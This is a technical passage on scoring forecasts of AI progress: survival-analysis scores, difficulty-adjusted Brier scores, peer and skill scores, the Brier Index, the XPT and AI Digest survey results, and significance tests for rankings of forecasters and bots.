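Survey respondents rarely give a probability for the exact date on which a forecast is checked. Grace and colleagues asked each person for three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents gave the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement.

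The choice of fitted curve matters most when forecasts are scored soon after the survey, because the first point is often ten years away. Suppose a respondent in December 2024 gave an event a 10% chance of happening within ten years and a 50% chance within 29 years. A gamma curve through those points gives a probability of about 0.3% for the 21 months to September 2026, while a lognormal curve, also a common choice, gives about 0.04%. If the event happens in that time, the two Brier scores are almost identical, but the log scores are −5.9 and −7.9, even though the respondent stated neither probability. The Brier score is safer for such surveys, and a better survey would ask directly about one, two and five years ahead.

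The form of a question can change the answers by more than most forecasting errors. In 2023, the half of respondents who gave years expected a 50% chance within 17 years that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The half who gave probabilities reached 50% at 34 years. Grace and colleagues weight both halves equally because they don't know which is more accurate. Once there are enough outcomes, a scorer could find out by grading the halves separately. Individual respondents are harder to grade because each answered for only four of the 39 tasks.

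### Scores from survival analysis

Medical researchers have long had the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. Their methods, called *survival analysis*, treat such cases as *censored*, meaning that the event had not happened by the last check. Several scores from survival analysis also work for AI milestones without changes. Below, G(t) is the forecast probability that AI reaches the milestone by date t, and T is the date of the last check.

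- The *censored log score* is the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the date AI reached the milestone, or ln(1 − G(T)) if AI has not reached it.
- The *time-dependent Brier score* is the ordinary Brier score of G(t) as a forecast that AI would reach the milestone by a chosen date t. The table for Noah and Mia uses this score at a single date.
- The *integrated Brier score* averages the time-dependent version over all dates up to T. Apart from the division by the length of the period, this is CRPS with the calculation stopped at the date of the check, and some statisticians call it the *survival CRPS*.
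- The *concordance index* is the share of pairs of milestones that the forecaster put in the right order, leaving out pairs whose order is still unknown.

The first three are proper. The concordance index depends only on the order of events, so a forecaster who is 20 years too slow on everything can still get a perfect result. It is useful for testing whether people know which tasks will be easy for AI. Alexander reports that the correlation between the order researchers expected in 2022 and the order in which milestones were reached was only about 0.1 to 0.2.

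Medical studies often need extra weights because patients leave at different times. Milestones are simpler to score because all the unreached ones were last checked on the same date.

These scores also make it possible to grade long-range forecasts early. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues each forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027. Lifland gave 10% by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030, and linear interpolation between those points gives about 16% by November 2027.

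If the milestone has not happened by the end of November 2027, Kokotajlo's log score will be −0.69 and Lifland's −0.17. If it has, they will be −0.69 and −1.83. A scorer can therefore separate the two forecasts more than two years before Lifland's median date. However, all three forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, the scorer will have to drop the question, so the organisers should say in advance what would count as a slowdown.

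## Allowing for easy and hard questions

A forecaster's average score depends partly on which questions they answered. Suppose Olga and Pete each answer ten yes/no questions about AI, some much easier than others. The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olga | 0.04 on each of 2 | 0.20 on each of 8 | 0.168 |
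| Pete | 0.06 on each of 8 | 0.24 on each of 2 | 0.096 |

Olga was more accurate on both easy and hard questions, but Pete's average looks far better because eight of Pete's ten questions were easy. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that an average Brier score can make people look more or less expert simply because of the events they chose to forecast.

Difficulty also limits how well a perfect forecaster can score. If an event has a true chance q of happening, the best possible expected Brier score is q(1 − q), which is about 0.05 for a 5% chance and 0.25 for an even one. Metaculus used this fact to defend its crowd's score of 0.207 on 64 yes/no questions about AI, which a critic had called near chance because answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Even a forecaster who knows the true probability expects to score worse than 0.207 when that probability is between 30% and 70%. When Metaculus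 simulated a world in which the crowd's average probabilities were exactly right, the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The score is therefore compatible with good forecasts of hard questions, but it doesn't prove that the questions were hard.

If everyone answers the same questions, difficulty doesn't affect who has the best average. It matters when people answer different questions, or when someone compares the results of two tournaments.

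### Comparison with chance

The simplest correction measures how much better a forecast was than a guess that treats every outcome as equally likely. Metaculus calls its version the Baseline score. From the values in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the formula for a yes/no question is

Baseline score = 100 × (ln(p) − ln(0.5)) / ln(2)

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.

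Comparing scores with chance doesn't help Olga. Chance is 50% on every yes/no question, so the scorer subtracts the same constant from easy and hard questions. Olga's Brier score beat chance by 0.082 and Pete's by 0.154, so Pete still comes first.

On numerical questions, the guess spreads its probability evenly over the range that the question's author allowed. The comparison is then

log score relative to chance = ln(forecast density at the outcome / density of the even spread)

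This removes the units, but the score now depends on the range. Suppose a forecaster predicts a benchmark score with a normal curve centred on 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the outcome is 40%. The forecast scores 1.38 if the question's author allowed answers from 0% to 100%, but 0.47 if the author allowed 20% to 60%, with a little probability left for anything outside.

The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament shows how hard such scores are to interpret. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned the tournament's 111 questions in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that the site's combined forecasts had an average log score of 0.701 in the tournament, against 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. This means that the tournament forecasts typically gave the outcome twice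 the density that an even spread would, compared with almost nine times for all numerical questions. About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat the even spread.

The gap could reflect poor forecasters, hard questions or narrow ranges. If the tournament's ranges were 4.3 times narrower than usual, relative to how uncertain the outcomes were, that alone would explain it. Prieto suggests that the questions were harder, or that they attracted fewer or less careful forecasts. But scores did not rise with the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100 per question, or fall when the outcome was further away. An earlier set of AI questions on Metaculus, answered by top forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged 1.766. This suggests that forecasts on AI questions don't always score badly, though that set had only 11 numerical questions.

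At least some of the low score seems to come from the forecasters' overconfidence. When a forecast was too optimistic about progress, the outcome landed below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, it would land between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th. A narrow range of possible outcomes makes a forecast look less impressive compared with chance, but it doesn't push outcomes into the tail of the forecast. Several of the bad misses may share a cause, though, which would make them weaker evidence of overconfidence.

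A comparison with chance also hides the direction of the errors. To find it, Prieto looked at the percentile of each forecast at which the outcome landed. Over all 69 questions there was no sign of bias, but the separate categories showed opposite errors:

- Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks.
- They overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers.
- They slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, by an amount that could be chance.

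Prieto doubts that some of these quantities are very informative about AI. One was the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations rather than AI. Another was the number of new papers over about six months, which may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. The average over all the questions therefore depends heavily on how many of each kind the organisers happened to write.

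The choice of score matters here as well. Metaculus's analysis of its AI questions, including this series, found that across 88 numerical questions the crowd had an average CRPS of 0.096, which is 44% less error than the even spread's 0.172. Prieto, however, summarized the tournament by saying that Metaculus narrowly beat chance. The two sets of questions overlap but are not identical, and part of the contrast probably comes from the log score, which penalizes overconfidence much more than CRPS does.

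### Comparison with a simple rule

Chance is an easy opponent. A more demanding comparison uses "no change" or "the trend continues" as the baseline. A *skill score* is the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removed:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's average score / baseline's average score)

The 44% above is a skill score with chance as the baseline. Wheatcroft's *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (2019) defines a skill score more generally as the gain in accuracy over the baseline, divided by the gain a perfect forecast would make.

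Suppose the "no change" rule has a Brier score of 0.05 on each easy question and 0.25 on each hard one. On the ten questions Olga chose, the rule averages 0.21, so her skill score is 1 − 0.168/0.21 = 0.20. On Pete's ten, the rule averages 0.09, and his skill score is −0.07. Olga now ranks first, and Pete does slightly worse than the "no change" rule.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) made this comparison with real forecasts. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts predicted developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual forecasters did not beat "no change" or an extrapolation of the trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.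 There was weak evidence that this median beat "no change", but none that it beat the extrapolation.

A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median of these participants, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile. The superforecasters and experts were clearly skilled, but the simple rules did at least as well.

The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. "No change" is nearly unbeatable on such questions but very weak on fast-moving ones, like most of those in the AI Digest survey. A skill score near zero in the XPT might therefore reflect more ability than a high one in a survey about AI. The error of a "no change" forecast measures how much a quantity changed, not how hard the change was to predict. A quantity that doubles every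 year is easy to forecast, but "no change" is off by half each time.

#### Why dividing by the baseline rewards misreporting

Skill scores also have a technical fault, which is clearest on a single question. Suppose the baseline gives an event a 10% chance, and Rosa believes the chance is 50%. If the event happens, the baseline's Brier score is 0.9² = 0.81. If it does not, the baseline's score is 0.1² = 0.01. The scorer will therefore divide Rosa's error by 0.81 in one case and by 0.01 in the other, which makes an error 81 times as expensive if the event doesn't happen. If Rosa reports p, the expected ratio is

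0.5 × (1 − p)² / 0.81 + 0.5 × p² / 0.01

This is lowest at p = 1.2%. Reporting 1.2% gives Rosa an expected skill score of +0.39, while reporting her true belief of 50% gives −11.7. A forecaster who understood the formula would report a probability far past the baseline, away from their belief.

The fault shrinks if the scorer averages scores over many questions before dividing, because each outcome then has little effect on the denominator. With ten independent questions like this one, Rosa's best answer is about 42%, and with 100 it is about 49.5%. A scorer with hundreds of unrelated questions can mostly ignore the problem, but surveys about AI usually have far fewer questions, and their outcomes tend to move together.

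Subtracting avoids the problem entirely:

gain over the baseline = baseline's average score − forecaster's average score

Rosa's reports cannot change the baseline's score, so her best strategy is still to report what she believes. Olga's gain on this measure is 0.042 and Pete's is −0.006, so they rank in the same order as with the ratio.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) shows that subtracting a baseline can never change the ranking when everyone answers the same questions, because it shifts everyone's average by the same amount. Vaticinus Research, which builds forecasting systems, confirmed this on 25 rounds of real forecasts. Subtraction changes the ranking only when people answered different questions, as Olga and Pete did. Subtraction also leaves each gain in its question's own units, so on numerical questions the scorer should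 subtract log scores, or errors on a scale chosen in advance.

### Comparison with other forecasters

If a question was hard, other people should have done badly on it too. The *peer score*, which Metaculus uses for its tournaments, is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and the log scores of everyone else who answered, multiplied by 100. With n forecasters, where pᵢ is the probability that forecaster i gave to what happened,

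peer score of i = 100 × (ln(pᵢ) − average of ln(pⱼ) over the other n − 1 forecasters)

Writing m for the average log score of all n forecasters, including i, turns this into

peer score of i = 100 × n/(n − 1) × (ln(pᵢ) − m)

The second form shows that the peer scores on a question add up to zero, because differences from an average always do. Peer scores also rank the forecasters on that question in the same order as the plain log score, because n and m are the same for everyone. The correction affects comparisons across questions, by removing from each question the part of the score that everybody shared.

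The event in the next table happened. Tom gave it an 80% chance and Uma gave it 50%. The third forecaster is either Vic, who gave it 20%, or Wen, who gave it 90%.

| Forecaster | Probability | Log score | Peer score if Vic takes part | Peer score if Wen takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 80% | −0.22 | +93 | +18 |
| Uma | 50% | −0.69 | +22 | −53 |
| Vic | 20% | −1.61 | −115 | |
| Wen | 90% | −0.11 | | +35 |

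Uma's forecast is the same in both cases, but her peer score falls from +22 to −53 because a better forecaster replaced a worse one. The same happens whenever hard questions attract specialists. Someone answering a question that only AI researchers attempt faces stronger competition than someone answering a popular question about share prices, and the peer score isn't adjusted for the difference.

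Metaculus gives the same warning about its tournaments for AI forecasting systems. Its crowd forecast on the main site averages a peer score of 12.9 and has ranked in the top ten in every two-year period since 2016. The same score in a bot tournament would mean something different because the opponents are different. A bot that Metaculus ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o with only small changes finished 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024 and 82nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus takes the drop as evidence that the competition improved, but notes that ranks are a crude measure because the number of entrants also changed.

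Peer scores sum to zero, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to learn whether AI moved faster than people expected. If every forecaster gives an event 2% and it happens, each gets a log score of −3.9 but a peer score of 0. Peer scores can therefore be used to rank forecasters but not to measure a surprise they all shared.

Metaculus averages each score over the whole period a question was due to stay open, counting zero for any time after an early resolution. If a question is due to run for four years but AI reaches the milestone after one, a forecaster who held a peer score of +80 throughout that year receives +20. The zeros seem unfair to someone who foresaw the early arrival, but without them forecasters could gain points by claiming near-certainty at the start and lowering the probability towards the end, because a question such as "Will AI do this by 2030?" can resolve early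 only as "yes".

In its tournaments, Metaculus adds up each person's peer scores, counting skipped questions as 0. It tried ranking people by their average score instead, but the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. Summing rewards people who answer many questions, but they still gain by skipping any question on which they expect to do worse than the field. Prizes also affect incentives. Sempere and Lawsen argued in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that, under the tournament rules of the time, people could improve their chance of a top place by distorting their true probabilities. Metaculus has since changed those rules, and considers the present ones essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions.

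### Estimating difficulty from everyone's answers

Peer scores treat all opponents as equally good. A statistical model can instead estimate each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty together. The best-developed example comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of how well AI systems predict events of all kinds.

ForecastBench did not need to adjust for question difficulty at first. In the original design, described in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), all the AI systems answered the same questions, the scorers filled in any gaps with a neutral forecast or the crowd's, and the ranking used plain average Brier scores. This method stopped working as new systems arrived and faced new questions every two weeks. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) introduced a difficulty-adjusted Brier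 score, which estimates difficulty differently for two types of question.

Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. For these, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market's own price on the day the forecasts were due. With p as the forecast, m as the market price, and y as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not,

adjusted score = (p − y)² − (m − y)²

If the market probability is 30% and a forecaster's is 40%, the adjusted score is 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13 if the event happens and 0.16 − 0.09 = +0.07 if it does not. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market.

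Other questions come from data series, such as share prices, and have no market. Here ForecastBench fits a *two-way fixed effects* model:

Brier score of forecaster f on question q = μ + α_f + γ_q + error

The term μ is an overall average, α is how much worse than average a forecaster is, and γ is how much harder than average a question is. Forecasters who answered several questions let the model compare how hard those questions were. Suppose Rita answered one easy question and one hard one, with Brier scores of 0.05 and 0.25. Pete answered only the easy question and scored 0.06, and Olga answered only the hard one and scored 0.20. Rita's scores imply that the hard question was 0.20 harder. Olga was 0.05 better than Rita and Pete was 0.01 worse, so the model estimates that Olga is 0.06 better than Pete, although the two never answered the same question.

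That comparison depends entirely on Rita. If she had been lucky on the hard question and scored 0.15, the model would have estimated it to be only 0.10 harder, and Pete would have finished 0.04 ahead of Olga. The real comparison between people and AI systems has had the same weakness. The superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions once, in July 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions, so Bastani and colleagues could compare the two only through the AI systems that came between.

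In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. It warned that extrapolating from the superforecasters' earlier results becomes less reliable over time, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems were being compared with superforecaster results that were two years old. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, but the institute had already made the same point about the extrapolation. An organiser of AI forecasts can easily prevent the problem by asking all forecasters a few of the same questions in every round.

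The model also assumes that a hard question adds the same amount to everyone's score. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested this on 423,396 forecasts of market questions. When the market's Brier score was higher on one question than on another, the average forecaster's was higher by only about two-thirds as much. Subtracting the market's full score therefore gives a small unearned advantage to people who answered more of the questions on which the market scored badly. For the superforecasters, who answered a mixture of questions, Dominus estimated the effect at only about 0.0006 on an adjusted score of −0.0173.

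Even with these faults, adjustment does better than the alternatives when question sets differ. Dominus cites a simulation in which the institute knew the forecasters' true skill and checked how accurately each method ranked them.

| Method | Rank correlation with true skill |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Skill score | 0.78 |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

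The institute designed both the winning method and the test. ForecastBench also has hundreds of yes/no questions per round, many with market prices, so it can estimate difficulty much better than a survey with seven numerical questions could. *An IRT forecasting model* uses an item response model that, unlike ForecastBench's, also lets questions differ in how sharply they separate good forecasters from bad ones, which requires even more data.

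The model estimates how hard a question was from how badly people did on it, a flaw that more data will not fix. If every respondent had expected a score of 10% on FrontierMath, the model would attribute their shared error to the question's difficulty, not to their misjudging AI. Peer scores also hide shared errors.

#### The Brier Index

An adjusted Brier score is hard to explain to an outsider, so in March 2026 ForecastBench began to publish a different number. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

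Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On this index, a perfect forecaster gets 100, and someone who always says 50% gets 50. The superforecasters' score of 0.086 became 70.6, and the 0.103 of the best AI systems at the time became 67.9. An index of 70.6 is what a forecaster would get by giving 70.6% to everything that happens and 29.4% to everything that doesn't, not the percentage of answers that were right.

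Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper because it always gives the same ranking as the Brier score. They published a correction on 5 March 2026 after a reader pointed out that this doesn't follow. Multiplying a proper score by a constant or adding a constant keeps it proper, but taking the square root generally does not. On a single question, the index is 100 × (1 − |p − y|), which is a rescaled absolute error and so rewards exaggeration.

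The incentive to exaggerate shrinks as the number of questions grows. Kučinskas and colleagues found that for ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the best forecast is already very close to 70%. The order of operations matters more. ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so forecasters rank the same as they would by average Brier score. Calculating an index for each question and then averaging the indices can change the ranking. Suppose ten events each have a 70% chance of happening and seven happen. An honest forecaster who says 70% every time has a Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 100% every time has 0.30. Averaging the Brier scores first gives them indices of 54 and 45. Averaging ten separate indices gives them 58 and 70, which ranks the exaggerating forecaster higher.

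The published index also can't be compared between dates. To make adjusted scores look like ordinary Brier scores, ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of its market questions, which changes as new questions resolve. Dominus shows that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. Their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed, but the average difficulty had risen by 37%. Anyone quoting the index should give its date, and adjusted Brier scores are a safer way to compare forecasters.

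### Four AI surprises among 38 questions

The XPT contains a puzzle that none of these corrections can solve. Four of its resolved questions were about what AI systems could do. Three asked about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading long texts). The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened.

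| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. Yet across all the short-run questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

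Both results can be true. If a scorer treats the four outcomes as events that happened, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. To match the experts' average over all 38 questions, the superforecasters needed to score an average of only 0.028 better on the other 34, which is the difference between forecasting 11% and 20% for an event that doesn't happen. Many of the XPT's questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and a habit of giving low probabilities is an advantage on those questions.

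On the climate questions, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts expected more than the superforecasters. The median superforecaster thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert thought $3.50, but the real cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million tonnes a year and the median expert 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts also expected faster change than the superforecasters on the AI questions, but there change was fast and the experts were closer to the truth.

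Subtracting a measure of difficulty does not solve this puzzle. On a question that both groups answered, the adjustment subtracts the same amount from both scores, whether it is based on chance, a simple rule, the other forecasters or an estimated difficulty, so the gap between the groups stays the same. The overall result depends on how many AI questions the XPT happened to include and how much weight they get. Someone choosing whom to trust about AI should look at the AI questions separately, but there are only four, and the rapid improvement of language models probably drove the outcomes of all of them.

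The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose views about distant risks deserved more weight. But the correlations they found between accuracy and estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This doesn't show whether accuracy on the AI questions alone would have been a better guide to beliefs about AI.

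## Ranking forecasters and testing whether the ranking holds

The XPT's overall result depended on how many AI questions the organisers had written, and every ranking depends on choices like that. After grading every forecast, a scorer still has to decide how much each question counts and how to treat skipped questions, then check whether the ranking would hold with a different set of questions.

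Two invented respondents to the AI Digest survey show how much these steps matter. Yara knows benchmarks well, and Zack better understands business and public opinion. The table gives their errors in logits for the four benchmarks scored in percent and as unsigned log ratios for the other questions.

| Question | Outcome | Yara's forecast | Zack's forecast | Yara's error | Zack's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
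| RE-Bench | 1.13 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 82% | 90% | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| Cybench | 82% | 70% | 60% | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| OSWorld | 72.6% | 70% | 55% | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| FrontierMath | 40.7% | 45% | 50% | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| AI company revenue | $30.4 billion | $12 billion | $25 billion | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Public concern | 0.625% | 2% | 1% | 1.16 | 0.47 |
| Average | | | | 0.46 | 0.54 |

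### Weights for questions and categories

Yara ranks first if every question counts equally. But five of the seven questions are about benchmarks, so benchmarks get 71% of the weight. If benchmarks, revenue and public concern each get a third, Yara's average error is 0.77 and Zack's is 0.43, so Zack ranks first. Yara leads only when benchmarks get more than about 64% of the weight.

When every question has equal weight, the weight of each topic depends on how many questions the organisers wrote about it. According to Epoch AI, the survey helps to track a worldview in which automating AI research leads to a surge in AI capabilities, and about half of the questions concern benchmarks related to such research. Equal weights therefore suit a scorer who wants to know who understands AI research, but someone interested in AI's economic effects would want revenue to count for much more. The AI Futures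 Project also had to choose weights when it averaged its *AI 2027* grades by category, and there too the weights changed the result.

Questions can also get extra weight unintentionally. Yara and Zack's scores differ by 0.73 on revenue and by 0.06 on RE-Bench, so revenue affects their ranking about 12 times as much. A scorer can reduce this imbalance by dividing the scores on each question by their standard deviation among all respondents. But that makes tiny differences count for a lot on questions where everyone nearly agreed. The standard deviation also depends on the outcome, so this method has the same problem as dividing by a baseline's error.

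### Skipped questions

Every question in the survey was optional, and at least 96 of the 413 people on the leaderboard skipped the one about revenue. The median forecast on that question was nearly half below the actual figure.

If the scorer averages errors over only the questions each person answered, people gain by skipping the ones they find hard. Skipping the revenue and public concern questions would cut Yara's average error from 0.46 to 0.22. A better rule gives each skipped question the error of the median forecast, which is 0.64 for revenue and 1.16 for public concern. Yara's average would then fall only to 0.42, and only because Yara's revenue forecast was worse than the median. With peer scores, counting a skipped question as zero has a similar effect.

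Both rules treat a person who skips a question as a typical forecaster on it. Someone who answers nothing therefore ranks in the middle, above everyone who did worse than average. When many people answer only a few questions, they cluster in the middle, and anyone who answers many questions reasonably well will rank near the top.

*AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses by Metaculus, reports that a bot running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 entrants in the Metaculus Cup of summer 2025, in the top 7%, and 37th of the 51 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Everyone who beat the bot was therefore a regular participant, and the bot was in the bottom half of that group. A different bot came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in spring 2026, but 33rd of 54 among the regulars. A leaderboard should show how many questions each entrant answered and include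 a separate ranking for those who answered most of them.

### The 2025 survey's leaderboard

According to Epoch AI, scores on the survey's leaderboard run from about −6 to 2. Epoch AI doesn't give the formula for these scores in its analysis, and neither do Binksmith and colleagues or the AI Futures Project in their accounts. Group averages close to zero suggest that the formula compares each person with the others, as a peer score does, but that is a guess. Without the formula, outsiders can't check how the leaderboard treats skipped questions or whether another reasonable method would produce a different winner.

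Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved, had therefore committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard. Anonymity removes the temptation to choose a method that makes one's own public record look good, but not the temptation to favour colleagues, three of whom, including Vollmer and Kokotajlo, appear by name. There is no sign that Lifland favoured them, but publishing the formula before the outcomes were known would have removed any doubt.

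A forecaster can rank high on the leaderboard with forecasts that were far from the truth. Ajeya Cotra came third, but reports on Planned Obsolescence having overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and having predicted revenue of about $17 billion when it reached about $30.5 billion. That revenue forecast was still slightly better than the median forecast of $16 billion.

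The leaderboard's lower tail is three times as long as its upper one. A relative score should produce this, because a forecast can't be better than perfect, but a careless one can be wrong by almost any amount. The long lower tail can distort comparisons of group averages. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 with those who expected this later. The table shows both groups' scores on the benchmarks related to AI research.

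| Group | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Expected it by 2030 | −0.014 | +0.023 |
| Expected it later | +0.059 | +0.088 |

The average for the 2030 group is negative, although at least half of its members scored above zero. If the group has about 200 members, three people scoring −5 instead of 0 would lower its average by 0.075, as much as the gap between the two groups' averages. But the medians differ by nearly the same amount, so a few terrible scores probably did not create the gap. Scorers should always report both the average and the median.

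Epoch AI found that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). If the two groups were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time. Assuming the usual two-sided test, the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to +0.24 for the later group's lead. The result doesn't show that the groups were equally accurate, because the data are compatible with a small advantage for the 2030 group and with a larger one for the later group.

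The test also treats the respondents as a random sample and the questions as fixed, so it estimates whether new respondents would show the same gap on the same benchmarks in the same year. Most readers want to know whether these groups would perform similarly on other questions. Adding respondents hardly helps answer that, because they would all be forecasting the same five questions about one year of AI progress.

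### How little linked questions can show

Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so a forecaster who is too cautious about one will often be too cautious about the others. Suppose that a forecaster's errors on n questions all vary by the same amount and that each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The questions then carry as much information about the forecaster's average error as this number of independent ones:

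effective number of questions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent benchmarks is 5/3, or about 1.7. Adding more benchmarks barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 2 here. A survey with 100 such benchmarks would be equivalent to one with 1.98 independent questions.

The next table shows the chance that the better of two forecasters finishes ahead. It assumes that the better forecaster's true average lead is a fifth of the standard deviation of the two forecasters' score difference on a single question.

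| Number of questions | Independent questions | Score differences correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 20 | 81% | 61% |
| 100 | 98% | 61% |

The figure of 0.5 is an assumption. Epoch AI notes that OSWorld and FrontierMath scores are quite correlated with scores on the other three benchmarks, and Binksmith and colleagues found that respondents who gave high answers to one question tended to give high answers to most others. Neither finding measures the correlation between forecast errors, which would take several years of surveys to estimate.

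These correlations are also a reason to give related questions less weight. If the five benchmarks together count as 1.7 questions, and revenue and public concern count as one each, the benchmarks get about 45% of the weight and Zack beats Yara. A better remedy is to collect forecasts in several separate years. If surprises in one year are unrelated to those in the next, four annual surveys like this one would provide as much information as nearly seven independent benchmark questions.

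### Testing the gap between two forecasters

A *paired test* removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others, by working only with the difference between two forecasters' scores on each question. If d is the average difference over n questions and s is the standard deviation of the differences, the test statistic is

t = d / (s / √n)

The denominator is the standard error, which measures how much the average difference would typically vary from one set of questions to another. With many questions, a t above about 2 or below about −2 is usually considered significant. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the Diebold–Mariano test, the version that economists use for forecasts made over time. When forecasts cover overlapping periods, the test adjusts the standard error for the correlation between neighbouring differences.

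*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) covers one of Metaculus's contests between professional forecasters and AI bots. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. On a peer score between two teams, that gap is about the difference between giving 50.13% and 50% to what happened. The p-value was 0.935, so a gap at least this large would appear about 94% of the time even if the teams were equally good.

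The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the 95% interval for the professionals' lead runs from roughly −6 to +6.5 points. At the top of that range, the professionals would have given the actual outcome a probability of about 53% when the bots gave it 50%. The summer contest cannot rule out a real lead of about that size for either team.

The previous contest gave a more precise estimate. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the professionals won by 1.25 points, with a 95% interval from −2.37 to 4.87, a little over half as wide as the later contest's. The fall in their lead from 1.25 to 0.26 points could easily be chance, and Wilson gives a p-value of 0.784 for it. By contrast, the professionals had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. The fall from 20.03 to 1.25 is about four times its standard error, so the bots' improvement over that period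 is very unlikely to be luck.

Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points, while a team of the top ten lost by 0.26. The top ten bots on any set of questions rank there partly by luck, so a scorer should choose the team on one set and test it on another.

#### Resampling the questions

The *bootstrap* measures the same uncertainty without a formula. The scorer draws n questions at random from the list of n, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ranking. After several thousand repetitions, the share in which each forecaster comes first shows how much the ranking depends on the particular questions. Each draw has to include every forecaster's score on the chosen question, so that the comparison stays paired.

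For Yara and Zack, the average difference over the seven questions is 0.086, with a standard error of 0.22. A paired test gives a p-value of about 0.7. In the bootstrap, Yara finishes first about two-thirds of the time, which is weak support for ranking Yara first.

A bootstrap that draws single questions treats the five benchmarks as unrelated. When questions are linked, the scorer should draw whole groups instead. Yara and Zack's seven questions form only three groups, which gives 27 possible draws, and Yara leads in 19 of them. With so few groups, the bootstrap is mainly useful for showing that the data can't support a ranking.

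#### Many forecasters and many tests

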